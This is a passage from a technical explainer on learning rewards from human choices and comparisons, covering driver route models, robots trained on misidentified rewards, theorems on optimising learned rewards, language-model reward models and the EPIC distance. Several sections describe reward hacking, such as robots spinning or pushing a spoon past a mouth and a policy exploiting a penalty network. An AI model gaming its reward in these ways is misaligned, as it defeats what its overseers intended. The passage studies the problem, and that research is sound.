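Zhao and Liang also trained on 80% of the trips of the 50 busiest drivers and tested on the rest, so the test covered new choices by the same people. Letting the model learn something about each driver raised the average log probability of the real routes from −4.206 to −3.869, which makes those routes about 1.4 times as probable under the model. Drivers seem to differ in lasting ways that a single set of preferences misses, but the improvement doesn't show whether they differ in values, habits or the streets they know.

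Distance was the most important feature in the neural model and both path-based models, but in recursive logit the most important feature was whether a road is a "living street", a type of street with low speed limits. Zhao and Liang suggest that this feature may have stood in for travel time. The models had different inputs, and the researchers measured importance in different ways, so the difference is less striking than it seems. Still, a planner who read recursive logit's weights as a description of drivers would get a strange idea of what they care about.

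### What a gap in accuracy means for the weights

When a flexible model predicts held-out choices better than a weighted model with the same inputs, the weighted model has missed a pattern, but its weights may still be right. For example, a driver may avoid one particular street because she once had an accident there. A flexible model can learn this and a weighted sum of time and fuel can't, but if the street is not unusually fast or economical, the weights learned for her may still be about right. If she instead avoids all narrow streets because they make her nervous, and narrow streets also use more fuel, the learner will wrongly attribute her choices to a concern about sustainability. This error could easily reduce predictive accuracy less than failing to learn that she avoids the one street.

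Tran and colleagues recommend a hybrid that helps to tell these cases apart:

reward = weighted sum of named features + correction learned by a neural network

The researcher restricts the correction so that it can't capture effects the weights should capture, and then reports whether adding it changes the weights. If accuracy rises and the weights stay the same, the missing pattern probably had little to do with the named values. If the weights change a lot, they had been capturing something else. Tran and colleagues would also check whether the weights imply sensible trade-offs. In discrete choice models, dividing the weight on travel time by the weight on cost gives how much a person would pay to save an hour, and a ridiculous amount is a warning even when the predictions are good. The Swiss weights don't allow this check, because they apply to a network's scores, not to minutes and francs.

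A small gap in accuracy doesn't guarantee that the learned weights are right, because wrong weights can reduce accuracy very little. They mostly reverse the order of nearly equal options, and the person's own choices between those are close to a coin toss. If the person picks the better option 55% of the time, a model that ranks the pair the wrong way round is right 45% of the time instead of 55%.

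Even for the worst-recovered Shanghai driver, the total loss in accuracy could be small. That driver gave no weight to fuel, the learner returned 15%, and the learned model misordered 5% of random pairs. Suppose a real driver with the same weights chose with some noise and took the better option 55% of the time on those pairs. The learned model would then predict 45% of those choices correctly, compared with 55% for a model with the true weights, which would lower its overall accuracy by half a percentage point. Telling 55% from a coin toss with reasonable confidence would take about 400 choices on which the two models disagree. Since they disagree on only one choice in twenty, that would require roughly 8,000 held-out choices from one driver, more than twice as many as all 388 Swiss passengers made together.

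## When accurate prediction goes with the wrong reward

For the Shanghai driver whose weights were recovered worst, the wrong weights might lower accuracy by half a percentage point. That estimate assumed the model only ranks trips like the ones in the data. A program that acts on a learned reward searches every trip it could take for the one with the highest score, and that trip may be unlike any that people have compared.

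Suppose the learner scores the familiar routes exactly right, but the town also has 1,000 back routes that the driver has never taken, each really worth −8. The learner's guesses for these routes are right on average but typically miss by 1.5 in either direction. The highest guess comes out at about −3.1, well above the tunnel's −5.3, so the program sends the driver down a back route, at a regret of 2.7. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-back trips include no back routes. The problem arises even though the errors average zero, because the program picks the route it overestimates most.

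### Robots that fold their arms

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem for rewards learned from comparisons. It used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate the comparisons and later to score the robot.

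The researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones to get trajectories ranging from expert to random. They compared every pair of 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a neural network reward on these comparisons, and tested it on all 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs.

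| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the two robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out poor training as the sole cause of the robot's failure. If it had been, the learned reward would still have scored the competent robot higher. In all three tasks it scored the failing robot higher, so training had found behavior that the learned reward favored.

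More data helped more in Feeding than in Reacher. In Feeding, success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Reacher, going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and success from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The Feeding robot's mistake is easy to reconstruct. The true reward includes a penalty for the distance between spoon and mouth. Among other things, the network receives the signed difference between their positions, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. Nearly every trajectory in the data brings the spoon in from the front. Call the spoon's position x, in centimetres in front of the mouth:

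| Spoon position x | True penalty, −\|x\| | Learned version, −x |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 (behind the mouth) | −20 | +20 |

The two rules give the same values on the first three rows, so they make the same predictions on any test set drawn from the same kind of trajectory. But a robot that maximises the learned rule pushes the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This is another case of partial identifiability, but here maximising the learned rule leads the robot directly to where the candidate rules disagree.

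In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when both came from the data. However, speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data, and the network had learned a small bonus for each unit of speed. The bonus hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the spinning robot moved far faster than anything in the data, and at those speeds the bonus exceeded the reward for touching the target.

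A fourth robot, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, was a milder case. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is a direct input to the network. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was wrong in the same way as the others. With 52,326, it scored the robot trained on the true reward at 816 and the robot trained on the learned reward at 191, which is the right order. The second robot still succeeded only 33% of the time, against 86% for the first, and Tien and colleagues attribute its lower success rate to its training. The comparison in the table's last column is therefore worth making every time.

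### What makes the wrong reward more likely

One cause is inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates that Reacher's network receives. Removing these distractors improved performance drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the problem came from the signed difference, which does affect the true reward but in a different form.

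Small errors in the comparisons could make the robot behave much worse without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. One simulated rater chose by the Bradley–Terry formula and so mislabelled nearly 3% of pairs. The model trained on its answers had a test accuracy at least as high as a model trained on perfect answers, but the robot trained with it did far worse. Some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% also led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. EPIC, a measure of the distance between rewards, was misleading in the same way when the researchers computed it on the training data.

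Hiding a cause did the most damage. When the Feeding network had no information about what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled everything, succeeding 4% of the time. In the same set of runs, the reward learned with all the causes visible led to 97% success. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. A system learning a commuter's values has the same problem if she cares about comfort and nobody recorded it.

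Itch scratching shows a similar problem with grounding. The network had all the low-level information it needed, such as positions and forces, but never learned what counts as a scratch. Adding one input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch increased performance drastically, but someone who already understood the value had to define that input.

All three main failures involve a clue that happens to accompany success. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) planted such clues in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, where the learner works only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In three of their six small grid worlds, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water is as good a sign of success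 as standing on the goal, but the agent can get calm water anywhere by standing still. In the other three worlds, the clue is a position or a colour that goes with the goal 90% of the time in training and loses that connection in testing.

Across five runs of each method, the average result depended mostly on how many runs had relied on the wrong clue. In a world with lava to avoid, ordinary learning from comparisons averaged a return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs did well and others failed outright. The data fit both rewards, and which one the network learned varied from run to run. Someone who checked only one run could easily have concluded that the method works.

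Their remedy picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the network's uncertainty and asks the rater to place it in a single ranked list. Each placement shows how the new recording compares with all the earlier ones. In the lava world this raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The gain was smaller elsewhere, and in one world every method failed. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence from five runs is modest. They also kept raters' mistakes rare, and the ranked list may be sensitive to such mistakes.

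### Same accuracy, different firefighters

The burning high-rise from the weight-recovery test gives a clearer comparison, because two learners with nearly the same accuracy led to entirely different behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' 2026 study of societies simulated 15 firefighters who share a grounding and hold five different value systems, with three firefighters to each. For each firefighter, the training data contained 100 comparisons of trajectories by overall preference and 100 for each of the two values, professionalism and proximity. The test data contained the same number of each. A second world, with 28 agents, has a car that should reach its destination, spare pedestrians and avoid bumps.

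One learner used only these recorded comparisons. It ran the grouping algorithm from the Swiss train study and passed the result to a reinforcement learner, which found a policy for each group's weights. The other two learners collected new comparisons during policy training. One was an existing algorithm without groups, and the researchers added a final sorting step to it. The other was the researchers' own algorithm, which updates the groups during training.

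Two measures compare a whole set of policies with the best policies under the true grounding. Hypervolume treats each policy as a point, with its average total on professionalism along one axis and on proximity along the other. Each point forms a rectangle with a chosen reference point, here (0, 0), and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Two policies at (4, 8) and (6, 5) have a hypervolume of 4 × 8 + 2 × 5 = 42. A policy with an average total of zero or less on either value adds nothing.

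Maximum utility loss is the largest gap, over all possible weights, between the utility of the best available policy and that of the best policy the learner found. If the learner found only a policy at (5, 5), an agent with equal weights loses 1, because a policy at (4, 8) would have given it 6 instead of 5. An agent who cares only about proximity loses 3, which is the maximum.

Representativeness is again the hit rate, now measured on held-back preferences. The table gives averages over ten runs, with hypervolume and loss computed over all the weights each learner considered.

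| World | Learner | Representativeness | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | recorded comparisons only | 0.915 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Firefighters | asks during training, no groups | 0.922 | 35.4 | 0.67 |
| Firefighters | asks during training, with groups | 0.968 | 39.0 | 0.12 |
| Firefighters | true grounding | | 40.5 | 0 |
| Car | recorded comparisons only | 0.771 | 0.56 | 14.8 |
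| Car | asks during training, no groups | 0.890 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| Car | asks during training, with groups | 0.908 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Car | true grounding | | 1.23 | 0 |

In the high-rise, a difference of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy separates a loss of 45 from a loss below 1. A loss of 45 is close to the worst possible in this world. No step is worth more than 1, and good policies put out the fire and rescue everyone in about ten steps, so their totals can't be much above 10. The worst-served firefighter must therefore have ended up at around −35 or lower after 50 steps. Each pointless action, such as evacuating an empty building, scores −1, and so does each step that leaves the firefighter incapacitated. Under this policy, the firefighter evidently spent most of the episode taking pointless actions or incapacitated, even though the learned reward ranked 91.5% of the held-back pairs correctly.

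Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the difference to where the comparisons came from. Four-fifths of the recorded trajectories came from near-optimal policies and one-fifth from random ones. The other two learners collected comparisons of trajectories from their own partly trained policies, so when a policy started to exploit a mistake in the learned reward, the next round of comparisons could expose it.

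This is the most likely explanation, but the study doesn't isolate it from other differences between the learners. The learner without groups could also query preferences under any set of weights, while the recorded data covered only the agents' own. It trained its policies for 250,000 steps rather than 200,000. Its grounding agreed with the true one on 92% of pairs for proximity, against 86%, although the two were level on professionalism. It also received about 1.5 million answers on overall preference, compared with 1,500 in the recorded data. That estimate comes from the published settings, under which it queried about 300 pairs of trajectories every 500 steps, each under ten sets of weights. A fair test would give the first learner a million more comparisons of the recorded kind and, separately, only 1,500 comparisons drawn from its own policies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that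 real applications will need far fewer queries.

Tien and colleagues had less success with a version of the same fix. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest robot, compared them with one another and with all the old data, and continued training the reward and the robot. Test error stayed very low, but the robots still performed badly. The size of the worlds may explain the different outcomes. The high-rise has only 2,000 combinations of situation and action, so a million answers can cover nearly everything a policy might do there. A robot arm moves through a continuous space, where closing one loophole usually leaves another.

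Even for the best learner, only about 47% of the group weights it settled on led to one of the truly best policies, though the small loss means the others came close. Sometimes two groups with clearly different preferences received the same policy.

### How small an error is small enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a learned reward's error as its average absolute difference from the true reward over the data, divided by the range of the true reward. If every possible step has some probability in the data distribution, however small, then an error close enough to zero guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a learned reward with no more than that error leads to a policy with high regret.

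The driver's routes show why both are true. If we add a mountain pass worth −20 to the highway (−5.4), the city centre (−5.6) and the tunnel (−5.3), the range of rewards is 14.7. A program will drive over the pass only if the learned reward ranks it above the other three routes. This takes the least error when the learned reward is right about those three and overrates the pass by 14.7. How much this adds to the average error depends on how often the pass appears in the data.

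| Share of the data on the pass | Average error that can send the driver over it | As a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.68 | 25% |
| 1% | 0.147 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0147 | 0.1% |

If a quarter of the data is on the pass, an average error below 3.68 in the learned reward rules out this failure. But if only 1% is, a learned reward with an average error of 1% of the range can still lead to the worst available choice. Test accuracy can also be high despite the error. If 2% of the held-back pairs include the pass, a model that misranks all of those pairs and ranks the rest correctly scores 98%, about the same as the feeding robot's reward.

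The same argument works for any bad policy whose steps make up less than a share ε of the data. A learned reward can give those steps the highest possible reward and match the true reward everywhere else. Its error is below ε, because it is wrong on less than ε of the data and by no more than the full range. The bad policy is then among the best under the learned reward, so a program may well choose it.

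The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of options grows. If a region has 10,000 equally terrible routes, at least one of them gets no more than a ten-thousandth of the data, however the data are distributed. A learned reward can then be completely wrong about that route with an average error of only 0.01% of the range. No reward learned from people is nearly that accurate. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and an actual network's errors need not fall where they would do the most harm. In the feeding task they did, because the data lacked the cases that would have corrected them.

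A common precaution is to penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy that people already trust. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches persist under this kind of regularisation, but it can provide a guarantee for policies that stay close enough. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a lower bound on the true improvement. Let r be the correlation between the learned and the true reward over what the reference policy does, and measure improvements in standard deviations of each reward. Then

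true improvement ≥ (learned improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved. For a policy that always takes one route, χ² is 1/p − 1, with p the share of mornings on which the reference driver took that route.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the new policy gains one standard deviation on the learned reward. If the reference driver took the route half the time, χ² is 1 and the true gain is at least 0.63. If the reference driver took it a tenth of the time, χ² is 9 and the lower bound is negative, so the new policy may be worse than the reference driver. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, calls it reward hacking when optimising a correlated reward leaves the agent with less true reward than the reference policy. In one simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, a policy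 hacked its reward by stopping cars indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

The precaution works only if the program measures the distance well. Tien and colleagues added a penalty based on a separate network trained to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the training data. The robot learned to exploit that network's mistakes too, and did worse than without the penalty.

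### Reward models for language models

The same question arises when AI companies train chatbots. A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answer to a prompt. It is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Researchers compare reward models mainly by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-back pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. There are vastly more than 10,000 possible answers, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here, and experiments are needed to find out whether accuracy is a good guide.

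In several studies, a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the language model trained with it. *R-Align* (2026) trained language models with different reward models and compared their quality with the reward models' accuracy. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the correlation was only 0.366, so accuracy accounted for about 13% of the variation in quality. The paper's own alternative measure, which aims to filter out verdicts that are right for bad reasons, had a correlation of 0.947. The correlation for accuracy was low partly because the reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict quality from.

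*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) has a cleaner design because it tests the same 17 reward models on two benchmarks. The researchers also used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model on prompts in many languages. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' quality, and that relationship could be due to chance. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. The difference comes from the pairs in each benchmark, so pairwise accuracy can be a good guide when the test pairs resemble the intended use. However, CARE was introduced in the same paper, and a team is likely to build a benchmark that suits the outcomes it cares about.

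The strongest case for accuracy comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two answers. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, which left more room for differences between them. The scores correlated strongly with the quality of best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. For full reinforcement learning, the researchers claim only that the benchmark is a helpful signal.

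Best-of-N is probably an easier case because it can't take the language model far from its usual behaviour. With four attempts, no answer becomes more than four times as likely as before. If scores follow a bell curve and their correlation with true quality is 0.9, choosing the best of 4 raises the learned score by 1.03 standard deviations, and the χ² divergence from the model's usual behaviour is 1.29. The formula from *Correlated Proxies* then guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.59 standard deviations. For the best of 64, χ² is 31 and the formula guarantees no improvement. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and it can make an answer that used to be extremely rare the usual one.

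Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect accuracy can be nearly useless for training, because accuracy ignores the gaps between scores. Learning depends on the reward variance, meaning how widely the scores differ across the answers that the language model currently gives. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to one over the cube root of the variance.

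Suppose a language model gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 40% of the time, and the excellent answer C almost never. An accurate reward model scores C, A and B at 1, 0.01 and 0, which is the correct order. The variance of its scores over the language model's answers is about 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.01², or 0.000024. An inaccurate reward model scores C, A and B at 0, 1 and 0, wrongly placing C below A and level with B. Its variance is about 0.24, which is 10,000 times as large. Other things being equal, the minimum training time is about 21 times as long with the accurate reward model. The inaccurate one moves the language model quickly from B to A but will never lead it to C. It would therefore look like the better reward model after a short training run, but not after a very long one.

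Razin and colleagues support this with experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that training with a learned reward model could beat training with the true reward if the learned model spread its scores more widely. *RewardBench 2* tests for a related weakness using questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if its scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

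The variance depends on which answers a language model tends to give, so a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for another. Malik and colleagues saw something like this in practice. The quality of the trained model could drop significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, so choosing the top reward model on the benchmark did not guarantee a good result.

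## Measuring the distance between two reward functions: EPIC and its variants

Held-out pairs and policy training test a learned reward function indirectly. Researchers can also compare it directly with the true one, without training anything. The obvious method, averaging the size of the difference over every step, fails even in a tiny example.

The driver can go from home to the office through the city centre for a reward of −5.6, or along the highway for −3.0 to the junction and −2.4 from there. The highway takes two steps and the city centre takes one, so we assume that a driver who goes through the city centre spends the second step waiting at the office for a reward of zero. This gives four possible steps. The table compares the true reward function with four altered versions.

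| Altered version | Average difference per step | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward doubled | 2.75 | highway |
| 1 added to every reward | 1.00 | highway |
| Potential shaping, with a potential of 4 at the junction | 2.00 | highway |
| Last stretch of highway scored −3.4 instead of −2.4 | 0.25 | city centre |

The version with the smallest difference is the only one that sends the driver the wrong way. Adding a constant is harmless here because both trips take the same number of steps. If the trip ended on arrival, a bonus for every step would favour routes with more steps.

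A useful distance should be zero for the first three versions and above zero for the last. The mathematical name for such a measure is a pseudometric. It has to meet three conditions:

- the distance from anything to itself is zero
- the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x
- the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z

Unlike an ordinary metric, a pseudometric can be zero for two different reward functions, which is what we want if they lead to the same behaviour.

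### How EPIC works

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a pseudometric called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Two reward functions count as equivalent if multiplying one by a positive constant and adding potential shaping gives the other. Equivalent functions have the same best policies in every environment, and the EPIC distance between them is zero.

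The calculation starts with canonicalisation, which rewrites each reward function in a standard form without shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × average of R(s′, A, S′) − average of R(s, A, S′) − γ × average of R(S, A, S′)

The small letters describe one step, from s to s′, and the capitals are random draws. S and S′ are states that the researcher draws independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. Each term has its own job:

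- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the step itself.
- The average of R(s′, A, S′) is the reward for going from s′ to a random state. A potential at s′ raises the step's own reward by γΦ(s′) and lowers this term by the same amount, so the two cancel.
- The average of R(s, A, S′) is the reward for going from s to a random state. A potential at s lowers both this average and the step's own reward by Φ(s), and subtracting one from the other removes it.
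- The average of R(S, A, S′) covers steps between any two states, so it is the same number for every step. It removes constant shifts and the average potentials left over from the other terms.

For the driver, let home, the junction and the office be equally likely draws, with γ = 1 and a reward that depends only on where a step starts and ends. The formula also needs rewards for moves that no road allows, such as jumping from the office to the junction, and the true function gives these zero. The average reward for leaving home is then (0 − 3.0 − 5.6) / 3 = −2.87. For the junction it is −0.80, for the office 0, and over all nine combinations −1.22. The first stretch of highway gets

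−3.0 + (−0.80) − (−2.87) − (−1.22) = 0.29

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical reward of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to junction | −3.0 | +1.0 | 0.29 |
| Junction to office | −2.4 | −6.4 | −0.38 |
| Home to office, city centre | −5.6 | −5.6 | −1.51 |
| Waiting at the office | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |

The canonical rewards look very different from the originals, but the highway trip totals −0.09 and the city centre trip, including its wait, totals −0.29, so the gap is still 0.2.

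The other half of the calculation compares the two canonical functions by their Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

Pearson distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the correlation is perfectly positive, about 0.71 if there is none, and 1 if it is perfectly negative. Multiplying either function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the distance.

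To calculate a correlation, the researcher has to decide how much each step counts, and these proportions are called the coverage distribution. If the four possible steps count equally, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0 for the doubled, shifted and shaped versions, and 0.13 for the version that penalises the last stretch of highway too heavily. Without canonicalisation, the Pearson distance between the true and shaped rewards would be 0.49.

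The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward can be queried only a limited number of times. Gleave and colleagues suggest using those queries to build a proxy, then comparing every learned reward with the proxy. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the truth, a learned reward within 0.10 of the proxy is within 0.15 of the truth.

When there is no true reward function to query, as with a real commuter, the paper suggests grouping reward functions learned with different methods or data, since a large cluster is more likely to be correct if several methods arrived at it. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a flaw. Several learners trained on the same Shanghai drivers could easily arrive at the same wrong weights for fuel.

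### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, which is 1 if every reward is either 1 or −1. K must be large enough that, for every step, K times the step's share of the coverage distribution is at least the probability that the best policy for either function takes that step at any given moment. If one of these policies takes a step that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no limit.

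The limit applies even to environments in which nobody has tried the learned reward, provided the coverage distribution includes the steps that matter there, but it is very loose. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.9, K is 10 and the distance is 0.05. The formula allows a regret of 80, but every policy's total lies between −10 and 10, so regret can't exceed 20. The distance would have to fall below 0.0125 for the theorem to give a limit lower than 20. K can also be much larger than 10. If all conceivable steps count equally on a grid with nine cells and five moves, K can be as high as 9 × 9 × 5 = 405.

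A large EPIC distance does not guarantee any regret. If every action sends the agent to a random state, all policies earn the same and regret is zero, however far apart the reward functions are. Skalse and colleagues later proved in the *STARC* paper that EPIC can be misleading.

### EPIC against two alternatives

Gleave and colleagues had no established rival to test against, so they built two.

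Episode Return Correlation (ERC) adds up the rewards of each complete episode under both functions and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. Shaping cancels out if every episode has the same start and the same end, as the driver's trips do, but not if drivers set off from two different homes. A huge potential at one home lowers the total of every trip from there by so much that it outweighs all other differences between trips. If both reward functions contain the same huge potential, the ERC distance approaches 0 even if they have nothing else in common. If the potentials have opposite signs, it approaches 1.

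Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) compares two reward functions by searching all the functions equivalent to the first for the one numerically closest to the second. Any reward function comes close to zero if it is scaled down far enough, so NPEC divides the distance it finds by the distance from an all-zero reward. The result can depend on which function comes first, so NPEC isn't a pseudometric. Except in small environments, it also relies on an optimiser that may not find the nearest point.

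The researchers first tried the three measures on reward functions they had written by hand. In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach a target. One reward function gives a reward of 1 near the target, and another is a shaped version of it. EPIC gave equivalent pairs like this a distance below 0.001, while NPEC gave one equivalent pair 0.58 and ERC gave one 0.56. A rough version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, and the full version took just under two hours. The paper reports NPEC's time as more than eight hours in one place and 31 hours in another. Training policies on all the rewards would have taken about four hours.

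EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that comparing trained policies may miss. For example, on a grid of nine cells, the reward functions Path and Cliff have the same best policy if every move succeeds, so training on either would give the same behaviour. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4, and the two best policies differ. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

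The more demanding test used learned rewards. In PointMaze, an agent has to get round a wall to a goal. The researchers trained reward functions in four ways. One fitted the true reward of each step directly, and another learned from comparisons of short trajectories. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function and a policy against each other, with the reward based on states alone in one version and on states and actions in the other. The researchers also wrote a deliberately misleading reward function called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

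They calculated each distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, taken from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored the policies by the true reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
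|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, EPIC separates the two good ones from the two bad ones under every coverage distribution, and the separation holds when the wall moves. It doesn't rank the good ones reliably. By EPIC distance, the function learned from comparisons is further from the true reward than the fitted one, but in the changed maze it led to better results than either, so differences at this level reflect policy training more than the rewards. Separating two clearly good functions from two clearly bad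 ones is also a fairly easy test.

The baselines, NPEC and ERC, were much more sensitive to coverage than EPIC. Under random movement, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the states-only AIRL reward as for the reward learned from comparisons. Under the expert's movement, it was only twice as large. The same ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 for ERC, and from about 8 to about 5 for EPIC.

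The AIRL results also show that judging a reward by the behaviour of the policy trained alongside it can mislead. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on either reward failed.

Mirage shows that EPIC itself can miss a false goal when the steps it is computed on rarely go there. The expert never goes near the false goal, so Mirage and the true reward are almost identical on the expert's steps. Only the mixture includes enough steps near the false goal to reveal the difference. The same problem may explain why Tien and colleagues found that EPIC looked good on the training data while the robot misbehaved. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps. They also tried four deliberately poor distributions, one of which confined the agent to a tiny square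 away from the goal. In that square, EPIC put the fitted reward further from the true reward than the worst AIRL reward. Under all four, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was at most about 0.04.

### The Shanghai weights as a distance

The Pearson distance also measures errors in value weights better than subtracting the weights does, because it accounts for the options. In the simulated road network, one driver had planted weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the recovered weights were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The Pearson distance between the planted and recovered weights depends on how the three scores vary together across options.

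To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the rewards are already in canonical form, that each score has a variance of 1, and that comfort is uncorrelated with the other two. Let r be the correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Then

variance of the true reward = 0.33² + 0.67² = 0.558

variance of the learned reward = 0.148² + 0.405² + 0.447² + 2r × 0.148 × 0.447 = 0.386 + 0.132r

covariance = 0.33 × 0.405 + 0.67 × 0.447 + r × 0.67 × 0.148 = 0.433 + 0.099r

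ρ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The values of r in the table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from the Shanghai data.

| r | ρ | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.908 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.934 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.07 |

The same error in the weights matters half as much when r is 0.9 as when it is 0. If the faster road nearly always saves fuel as well, giving sustainability some of efficiency's weight hardly changes the reward. If fast roads tend to burn more fuel, as the tunnel does, the two values conflict and the error matters more. At r = 1, swapping weight between them has no effect on the reward, and the remaining 0.07 comes from the inflated weight on comfort. At r = 0, ρ equals the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, so using cosine similarity amounts to assuming that the values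 are unrelated.

If the scores follow a bell curve, two reward functions at a distance of 0.09 would rank about 6% of random pairs differently, and about 12% at 0.18. The learned model in the road network misordered 5%, which is closer to the correlated case. The assumptions are too crude to infer the real correlation from this result.

### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC's canonicalisation averages over moves between any two states, possible or not. Gleave and colleagues do this on purpose, because a move that is impossible now may become possible when the environment changes. This works for a hand-written reward function, but a neural network's reward for an impossible move is unreliable because its training data contains no such moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

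Suppose a learner assigns the correct reward to all four steps the driver can take, but gives +9 to a jump from the junction back home, which no road allows. The error never affects the driver's route, but it changes the average reward for leaving the junction, and therefore the canonical rewards of both stretches of highway. The EPIC distance is 0.45, more than three times the 0.13 for the reward function that sends the driver through the city centre.

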